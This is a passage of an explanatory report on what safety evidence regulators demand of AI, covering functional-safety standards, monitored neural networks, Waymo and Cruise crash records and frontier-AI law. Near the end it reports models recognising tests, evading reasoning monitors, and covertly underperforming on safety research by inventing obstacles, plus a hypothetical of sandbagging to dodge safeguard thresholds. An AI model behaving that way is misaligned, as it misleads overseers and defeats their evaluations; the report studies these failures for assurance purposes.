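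This too is substitute evidence, based on careful preparation of data instead of careful programming. ISO and IEC concede that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. As with the technique tables for ordinary software, nobody has shown how much these methods reduce the failure rate.

TR 5469 is also only guidance. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) points out that it contains no requirements, though courts may still treat such documents as a statement of good practice. The IET, a British professional body for engineers, has also published guidance, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). Its contributors, who included former nuclear and workplace safety inspectors, thought developers would have to fill the gap left by conventional methods with "alternative safety arguments".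 They also warned that following their guidance might not be enough to comply with the law.

### Slow progress towards firmer rules

A successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will have several parts. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together. It will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional protection for equipment that AI controls, and AI as a development tool. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In July 2026, Lundteigen described the work as still in progress.

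The original entry in IEC 61508 may also change. In TR 5469, ISO and IEC list it as under review for future editions.

Railway engineers have been more cautious. In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to its software standard, published in part as iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. The draft keeps the entry on AI but clarifies that it applies to software that runs on the railway, not directly to development tools. An engineer may therefore use a language model to draft test cases, provided that people check the output and record which model version produced it. If the supplier runs the model online and keeps changing it, the engineer may need special arrangements to reproduce the result later.

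The drafters name four problems with using machine learning in software that runs on the railway, and they are not confident that anyone can solve them, even with techniques now under development. Developers cannot be sure that the training data are complete, that the tests cover the trained software, or that it has learned the right function. Small deliberate changes to an input can also mislead it. These problems are a strong reason to keep the restriction on signalling, where conventional software already works well, but a weaker reason to keep it for tasks such as spotting an obstacle on the track, which conventional software does badly.

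### Aviation, cars and nuclear power

EASA has gone furthest in describing what should replace development assurance. In guidance it expanded in March 2024, it calls the replacement "learning assurance". The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data represent those conditions, controls the training, and tests the model on data that were not used in training. The developer must then show that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the version that passed the tests. Engineers at Sizewell B made a similar check when they compared the source code with the machine code.

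EASA's guidance covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (level 2), but not yet the more independent systems of level 3. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed rules on AI trustworthiness, which cover the same two levels. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a matching industry standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its drafts cover models that developers train before installation and then freeze. These limits leave a person able to catch mistakes, but the 737 MAX accidents showed that it is risky to assume a crew will do so.

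Carmakers began using machine learning before their standards covered it. The Analog Devices engineer could find no mention of AI in ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics in cars, although the industry already seemed to be using it widely. ISO 21448 later addressed part of the gap by covering hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but does not recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It calls for a structured safety argument from the maker, with evidence about the data, the model and its performance in use. Makers can evidently have more freedom to use a technique when a standard omits it than when a standard labels it "not recommended", even if the evidence is equally poor.

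In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise operators to consider how much harm a failure could cause and how independently the AI acts, and to design the rest of the system to contain the AI's mistakes. They also expect existing nuclear standards to apply as far as possible. In Britain, these would include ONR's ceilings on claims for computer-based systems.

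### A network with a verified monitor

The most practical way to contain a neural network's mistakes is to let it propose actions and have a much simpler monitor check them. The safety claim then depends on the monitor, so developers don't have to establish a failure rate for the network. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early version of this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

Suppose a network chooses the factory truck's speed and route to save time. A separate monitor has its own laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest object ahead. Before each command reaches the motor, the monitor calculates how far the truck would travel before stopping:

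$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v* is the proposed speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, and *a* is the braking rate. With a delay of half a second and a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, the truck needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and 3.75 metres from 3 metres per second. If the path is clear for 3 metres, the monitor allows 2 metres per second but rejects 3 metres per second and applies the brakes.

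This works because the monitor has a simpler task than the network. It uses only a distance and a short formula, and does not have to determine whether the object is a person or where it is going. Engineers can therefore develop it to IEC 61508 by the usual methods, and might prove that its program matches the formula. In TR 5469, ISO and IEC treat such a separation as moving the network to usage level C.

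The designer has to choose the monitor's reliability target carefully, because the safety claim can still depend on how often the network proposes a collision. If the monitor fails on one demand in 1,000 and the network proposes a collision once a year, the truck hits something about once in 1,000 years. If a retrained network proposes a collision on each of 250 working days a year, the truck hits something about once in four years.

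The designer can avoid this by treating the monitor as a function that acts continuously. If its hardware fails dangerously at most once in five million hours, which is within the SIL 2 range, and the truck runs 5,000 hours a year, such failures can cause a collision at most about once in 1,000 years. This holds even if the network would cause a collision every minute without the monitor.

A design mistake in the monitor is harder to deal with. For example, the scanner may sweep at ankle height and miss the raised forks of a parked forklift. How often this causes an accident depends on where the network drives. If developers train the network to save time while the monitor is running, it could even learn to drive more often where the scanner misses obstacles, because the monitor never stops it there. Years of safe operation with one network may therefore be weak evidence that the same monitor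 is safe with another.

The monitor also slows the truck. A careful designer would assume that someone might walk towards the truck at 1.6 metres per second while it brakes. With 3 metres clear, that assumption cuts the highest permitted speed from about 2.6 to about 1.3 metres per second. ISO and IEC warn that if the limits are too tight, the system behaves just like its limiter and the network adds nothing.

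### When a monitor is not enough

The design fails when there is no simple check for a safe output. If a network examines an X-ray and reports no tumour, the only way to check the answer is to examine the X-ray again, which is as difficult as the original task. Much of the advice a general-purpose model might give is also as hard to check as to produce. A second network could do the checking, and TR 5469 allows this if the developer considers how independent the two are. But the evidence for the second network has the same gaps as the evidence for the first. If both learned from the same images, they may also miss the same cases, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. A network's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a check, since networks often give wrong answers with high confidence.

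The design also needs a safe state, and the monitor must act while the system can still reach it. Stopping is a safe state for a factory truck but not an option for an airplane in flight. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network meant to keep it controllable after damage to its control surfaces. If a monitor blocked the network's commands on a damaged airplane, it would need a fallback, and the conventional controls might be unable to fly the airplane. NASA's network also kept learning in flight, which TR 5469 allows only for AI that is isolated from the safety function.

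Ladkin uses this kind of adaptive control to argue that TR 5469 describes AI too narrowly. The report describes a conventional algorithm that uses a trained model to produce, for example, a prediction, whereas the network in an adaptive controller helps determine the commands that move the airplane. His objection to the report's general description is fair, but TR 5469 also discusses ways to restrict a controller's commands. For a system that moves continuously, it suggests defining a mathematical boundary around the states from which the system can still be kept safe, and having a monitor intervene before the system crosses it. Engineers can calculate such a boundary only if they have a good model of how the system moves, and damage to the system can make that model wrong.

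## Driverless cars: evidence gathered by operating in stages

A simple monitor can stop a factory truck in time, but no equally simple check can recognise every danger in city traffic, so developers of driverless cars depend heavily on driving records. Ten years ago, it looked impossible to record enough miles before putting the cars into service. Regulators have instead let companies start with a limited service and expand it as their records grow.

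### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. They started from the American road death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule for failure-free testing, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

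Proving an improvement takes much longer, because testers have to tell two similar death rates apart. If the cars really caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would need about five billion miles for an even chance of showing it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, the figure rises to 215 billion. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

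Google's project later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the company adds 50 million miles a quarter, so it probably passed 300 million in August. RAND's hypothetical fleet would need more than two years to drive 50 million miles.

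Waymo has driven RAND's 275 million miles, but one of its cars was involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Because the Waymo was stopped, whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition. Waymo also used many versions of its software over those miles. At its present pace, it would need more than 50 years to drive 11 billion miles.

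Waymo collected this evidence by putting its cars into service, and Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could collect it before then.

### Permission in stages

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering a service to the public. A permit can limit the cars to certain streets, speeds, hours and weather. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes a similar progression across the industry, from pilots in small areas, often with a person ready to take over, to paid service over larger areas.

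In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards and do not need federal approval before selling them. The standards deal mostly with equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, so an ordinary car with extra sensors can meet them even if nobody sits behind the wheel. A vehicle without mirrors or a steering wheel needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). An exemption can usually cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

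In 2020, NHTSA exempted Nuro's delivery robot from rules including those on mirrors and windscreens. The robot carried no people and could not exceed 25 miles per hour. In 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its taxis, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on public roads. These exemptions resemble the FAA's exemptions for aircraft, but they concern the vehicle's equipment, and neither company had to show how often its software would cause a crash.

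NHTSA has relied on reporting instead. Since 2021, it has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, at first including those with only trivial damage. In June 2025, it raised the threshold closer to the point at which a driver would report a crash to the police.

Many developers also write a safety case. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. A developer might claim that its car yields to pedestrians at night, and support this with simulations, track tests and road data. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the 2019 draft covered what to argue but not how. The draft's preface also stated that conformance did not guarantee a safe vehicle. An assessor can use UL 4600 to find gaps in an argument, but the standard does not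 set a required crash rate.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, but it is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover. The government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or to give false safety information.

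Many countries, but not the United States, use vehicle rules set by the United Nations. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It has expanded in stages, first limiting these systems to 60 kilometres per hour and, since 2023, allowing up to 130. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader draft that would require a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring of the cars in use.

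### What Cruise told its regulators

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

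Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. The DMV later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. A law firm hired by Cruise found that the staff had intended to show the whole video and rely on it instead of describing what happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although many employees already knew about it. Cruise also left it out of its first written report to NHTSA.

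The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, obtained the full video, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In a separate criminal case, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

The limits on Cruise worked in one respect, because the fleet was small and the DMV could take it off the road in a day. But the DMV took three weeks to learn that it should. It had based each expansion on Cruise's record while relying on Cruise to describe that record, and a company seeking its next permit has a reason to describe its record favourably.

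The record was also too short to reveal this fault. When Cruise recalled its 950 cars, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about five million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of seeing at least one such crash in that distance was between 5% and 39%.

Outsiders cannot compare Cruise's overall crash rate with Waymo's. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. But only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to turn such a count into a rate, and no national rule requires companies to publish that data.

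### Waymo's crash record

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They read 736 crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They then compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways. Waymo's own researchers use similar data but adjust the human rate for unreported injury crashes and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. A third study, by researchers at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims.

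| | IIHS | Waymo | Swiss Re and Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million | 25.3 million |
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | To June 2026 | To mid-2024 |
| Measure | Crashes with a nonfatal injury | Crashes with any reported injury | Claims for injury |
| Reduction compared with human drivers | 81% | 82% | 92% |
| 95% interval | 68% to 89% | About 79% to 85% | About 72% to 99% |

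The intervals in the last two columns are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes or claims, with the human rate taken as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. That is 95% fewer, with an interval of roughly 85% to 99%.

IIHS and Waymo find almost the same reduction in injury crashes, although their underlying rates are very different. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS puts it at 1.49. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes, 0.67 per million miles against 0.28, partly because IIHS excluded crashes too minor for most people to report. Comparing Waymo's count of its own crashes with the IIHS rate for human drivers would show a reduction of only about 55%. The agreement between the two studies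 is reassuring because each applied its own standard consistently to Waymo's cars and human drivers.

Some of the reduction in injuries occurred because about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted were empty, so fewer people were there to get hurt. But empty cars cannot explain why crashes of all kinds were 68% less frequent. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, though Austin had only two crashes. IIHS found three collisions with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's larger and more recent data show 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

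Nobody can yet firmly compare Waymo's fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one in its 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six fatal crashes, and Waymo would need fewer than two to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Waymo's page reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries.

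Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make the cars safe, and that their results may not hold for other companies or new cities. Within those limits, the evidence is strong. Staged operation has answered the question about injuries, which RAND thought could be answered, but has only begun to answer the one about deaths.

### How far a safe record can carry the next stage

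Before each expansion, a regulator has to decide how large the next stage can be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give a way to calculate this. They calculate the chance that the fleet will get through a limited further period without a mishap, such as a serious crash that the software causes, rather than trying to establish a crash rate for the life of the fleet.

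As in Rushby's argument about perfect software, the assessor starts with some confidence *c* that the cars have no fault that would ever cause a mishap. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty fleet would have got through the past period without one. If the next stage is *k* times as long as that period, the chance of a mishap during it is

$$P(\text{mishap}) = \frac{(1-c)\,(x - x^{k+1})}{c + (1-c)\,x}$$

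The denominator is the chance of a clean record so far. The numerator is the chance that the fleet is faulty, had no mishap in the past period, and has one in the next. Since nobody knows *x*, the assessor uses the value that makes the risk highest.

Suppose a fleet has driven one million miles without a mishap. The table gives the highest possible risk for the next stage.

| Length of next stage | Initial confidence 50% | Initial confidence 90% |
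|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 17% | 2.6% |
| 5 million miles | 35% | 6.0% |
| 10 million miles | 40% | 7.3% |

After one million miles without a mishap, a regulator who started with 90% confidence and accepts a 6% risk can allow five million more. If those also pass without a mishap, the same rule allows another 30 million. A regulator who started with 50% confidence could not allow even one million more at that level of risk. With no initial confidence, the method gives no assurance, however long the record. The initial confidence has to come from simulations, track tests and the developers' methods. If that confidence is too high, people who never agreed to take part in a test bear the risk.

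A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. Suppose five vehicles have run for two years without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. If the allowance is five times that record, the fleet may run for another 600 vehicle-months, which would take ten years at its current size. If the company adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year extends it to about 15 months. The company can keep expanding as safe miles accumulate, but the regulator has less time to notice a problem.

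This version of the method suits simple vehicles, such as trucks in a mine. Bishop and colleagues do not think anyone can be very confident that a car in city traffic has no dangerous fault, so for the start of road testing they suggest confidence in a very low accident rate. If an assessor is 80% confident that the rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accidents in each stage, the stage can be about three times as long as the record so far. One car could run for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. At 10,000 kilometres per car each month, the threefold approximation holds for about the first 100 car-months. Over much longer distances, even an acceptably safe fleet will have accidents, and the method gives no guidance after that because it assumes there have been none.

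Initial confidence can also shorten the test that RAND described. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) develops a related method. According to Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. That is still a lot of driving for a car not yet in service, and such strong confidence would be hard to justify so early.

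### When staging works

Limiting the miles driven limits the harm only if a single failure cannot do too much damage. A car crash rarely kills more than a few people, so a regulator can accept some risk of a crash in order to gather evidence. But cars that run the same program can also fail together. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road because remote staff could not answer their requests for help quickly enough. The stopped cars caused traffic jams, but a shared fault that made cars ignore pedestrians would be much worse, and it could do more harm in a larger fleet.

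Someone outside the company must also be able to see the failures. Crashes leave damage, witnesses and police reports, but other failures are less visible. In 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. No child was hurt, so the cases do not appear in any injury rate. The district knew about them because its buses carry cameras.

Even a complete list of failures may lack important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a car's planned movement. The monitor can err by braking needlessly or by failing to brake when it should. If the log records only that the monitor made an error, an assessor may become dangerously overconfident, even when using the data cautiously. The log should record which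 kind. This can be difficult because, once the monitor has braked, someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't. Public crash reports have similar gaps. In nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read, companies had blacked out some of the text, and in some cases all of it.

Regulators also need to be able to stop the cars. This is fairly easy when a taxi company owns the fleet and can recall it to a depot. It would be harder if millions of people owned the cars and depended on them to get to work. Regulators are therefore most able to stop the cars in the early stages, when they know least.

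Software changes are the hardest problem for staged evidence. Bishop and colleagues' calculation assumes that neither the cars nor their surroundings change between the past record and the next stage. Waymo's safety record over 271 million miles is an average across many software versions, and a new version might be worse than that average. The company can count earlier miles as evidence for the new version if it can show the change did not make the cars less safe, but that evidence may also be uncertain. In Austin, the school district reported that some cars passed stopped buses even after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it.

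The size of the fleet helps, because at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reports, a new version drives about 17 million miles in a month. If it were as dangerous as human drivers, it would probably have three or four crashes with serious injuries in that month, and the chance of none would be about 3%. But if it doubled Waymo's own rate of such crashes, the expected number would rise only from about 0.2 to 0.4, too small a change to notice. Crashes with minor injuries are a better warning, because a doubling would raise the monthly number from about 11 to 23, but they warn of serious crashes only if the same faults cause both. Years of minor collisions might never have revealed the fault that made the Cruise car try to pull over with a woman underneath it.

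## Frontier AI: what evidence is required and what cannot be produced

Regulators of driverless cars can measure crashes per mile, but nobody has found a similar measure for frontier AI. Models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude follow instructions in ordinary language, and the same model may draft a letter, repair a bank's software and answer a question about viruses. Lawmakers worry most about catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. They have begun to demand evidence about these dangers, but the main rules in Europe and the United States set no maximum failure rate.

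### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can meet them by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter is available on *Safety & Security Chapter*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Under the code, the company must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each large-scale danger, though the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". It must also define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what the model can do. For example, one tier might begin where a model can guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon.

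The company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for weaknesses in its evidence, such as tests that did not reveal everything the model could do. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, then reassess the risks. Missing evidence should therefore count against release. But the company chooses the tiers and the margin, and the code does not specify how wide the margin should be. A recital on the precautionary principle mentions risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but it calls only for companies to consider trends in AI research and adoption when they identify risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

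California requires disclosure from large AI developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, regardless of their capability. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set and test their own danger thresholds, and must summarise the results when they release a model. A developer that admitted it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold would apparently still comply, provided its framework allowed the release.

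In March 2026 New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act that closely tracks California's law, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. A note in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) confirms that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops that ban. Instead, a large developer must file a statement with the state before it operates a model there, as it might for a licence. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not safety.

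Several bills before Congress would go further. In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three newer proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, which would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also require models to meet government safety standards, so the regulator would probably set any failure rate. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force. The White House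 has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### What the companies require of themselves

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the frameworks that the main developers had published by November 2025. In those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the company names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that comparing test results with capability thresholds is not the same as estimating risk. A model may be able to help a terrorist, but the risk also depends on how many terrorists would try to use it, whether the safeguards would stop them, and what else they would need.

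OpenAI's framework has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal group judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise that risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

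| Rule or framework | Evidence it asks for | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Risk estimate in words or numbers, with the company's justification | The company holds the model back or adds safeguards until it judges the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Release remains legal, but the state can penalise false statements and breaches of the company's own framework |
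| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | Much the same as in California, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Compliance with future government standards | The government could block release |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Enough to win approval | No release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent evaluation, without binding federal standards | The government could block a model it considers dangerous |
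| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Qualitative judgement about capabilities and safeguards | Leadership decides, and may apply safeguards as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Qualitative judgement about a safety case | No release of a model at a critical level until reviewers find the case adequate |
| Anthropic's policy (February 2026) | Published risk reports with qualitative judgements | No automatic bar on release |

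### Khlaaf's objection to integrity levels

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, explains why a regulator could not fill the gap by giving a model a safety integrity level (SIL). Khlaaf points out that engineers derive a SIL from the size of a hazard and the risk that people will tolerate. If a model can fail in ways nobody has seen before, engineers cannot quantify its hazards and so cannot calculate a SIL.

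They would also struggle to show that a model had reached the level, because Khlaaf finds that many of the methods behind a software SIL do not transfer to machine learning. A model's design determines its learning process but not what it learns. Methods that measure the random failure of parts would not help either, because a model's dangerous behaviour has systematic causes. Khlaaf warns that borrowed safety terms can give false assurance. For example, people could trust a model labelled "SIL 3" because they associate the label with a process that nobody had carried out for that model.

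Khlaaf proposes that developers and auditors assess each application separately and define its operational design domain, a term from driverless cars for the conditions in which a system should work properly. A hospital that wanted a model to summarise patient records would specify the users, the data, the surrounding software and the patients it might affect. She compares this to aviation, where the FAA approves particular aircraft designs and has no procedure for approving vehicles in general. She considers the risks of a general model intractable to evaluate without such limits, because it has too many possible uses.

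This is good advice for the hospital, but it helps much less with catastrophic misuse, because someone who wants a biological weapon will ignore the developer's list of approved uses. Khlaaf's paper also doesn't cover how to determine the likelihood of harm, so even a carefully defined application would still lack a failure rate.

### Why the rate keeps changing

A developer could avoid the problem of the missing function by defining a failure directly, for example as giving someone substantial help with a biological weapon. Specialists would have to judge whether each answer helped that much, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement, but they could try to count failures. The harder problem is that the count depends on who uses the model and for what.

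The operational profile of a general-purpose model changes constantly. A company may test a model as a chatbot, and a customer may then connect it to an email account, a payment system or laboratory equipment. Testers cannot draw a representative sample of the model's future uses because some of them have not been invented yet.

Deliberate misuse makes the required evidence even harder to produce, because attackers choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that its filters had cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who tried 100 different attacks would still get through at least once about 99% of the time. Attempts with similar attacks are not independent, and the company can ban suspicious accounts, so a real attacker may succeed much less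 often. But if one attacker publishes a successful method, thousands of people can copy it, which would raise the failure rate overnight without any change to the model.

Developers also release new model versions several times a year and adjust the safeguards between releases. Under Littlewood's cautious rule for repaired software, the count of failure-free use should restart after each change.

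### A million trials and a year without catastrophe

Suppose testers overcome all these difficulties and run a million independent trials that perfectly represent real use, without a failure. By the 3/*p* rule, they can say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most three times in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, that bound still permits

$$\frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 3{,}000 \text{ failures a day}$$

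The true number could be zero, but the tests cannot show that. To show that the model fails less than once a year at this level of use, testers would need about 1.1 trillion trials without a failure. Users would generate that many answers in three years, but somebody would have to check every one, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

Whether 3,000 failures a day would be a disaster depends on how often a failure leads to a catastrophe, and nobody has the data to tell whether that is one time in a million or one in a billion. The first rate would mean a catastrophe about every 11 months, and the second about every 900 years.

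Analysts could instead count catastrophes rather than individual uses. If a year passes without one, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is at most three a year. If a version is in service for just two months without one, the limit rises to 18 a year. More users do not shorten the wait, because analysts can observe only one world, whereas a laboratory can test a thousand relays at once. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is therefore poor evidence that the risk is low. Analysts can learn more from near misses, as aviation regulators do, if they can work out how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

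### Models that recognise a test

Both calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, but an AI model can behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, records more signs that the model recognised evaluations. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In simulated workplace tasks, it took fewer improper actions than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. This may be a real improvement, but a model that was only better at recognising simulations could produce the same result.

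Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in all of them. Then only about 10,000 of a million clean trials provide evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the upper bound on its failure rate in such situations rises from three in a million to three in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no bound. Testers cannot easily tell how many tests a model recognises, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

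A model may also do worse on a test than it could. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and 16% when they were presented as research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results. The underperformance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

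These tests did not measure dangerous capabilities, but tests that do also assume that the model is trying. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that completes 50 of 100 dangerous tasks. A model that could complete 64, but held back in the same proportion as GPT-6 Astra, would complete 40 and avoid the extra safeguards. Testers can reduce this risk by training a copy of the model to do well on similar tasks, but they cannot be sure that the training has brought out the model's full ability.

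The law offers only limited help here. SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it, but the developer can't report deception it hasn't noticed.

### Risk thresholds and expert estimates

A threshold for catastrophic risk is easy to propose but hard to verify. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years at a single site. A regulator could adopt a similar threshold for an AI model, since SB 53 also uses a figure of 50 people, though it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. To confirm at 95% confidence that the model met the threshold, the regulator would need 15,000 years without such an accident.

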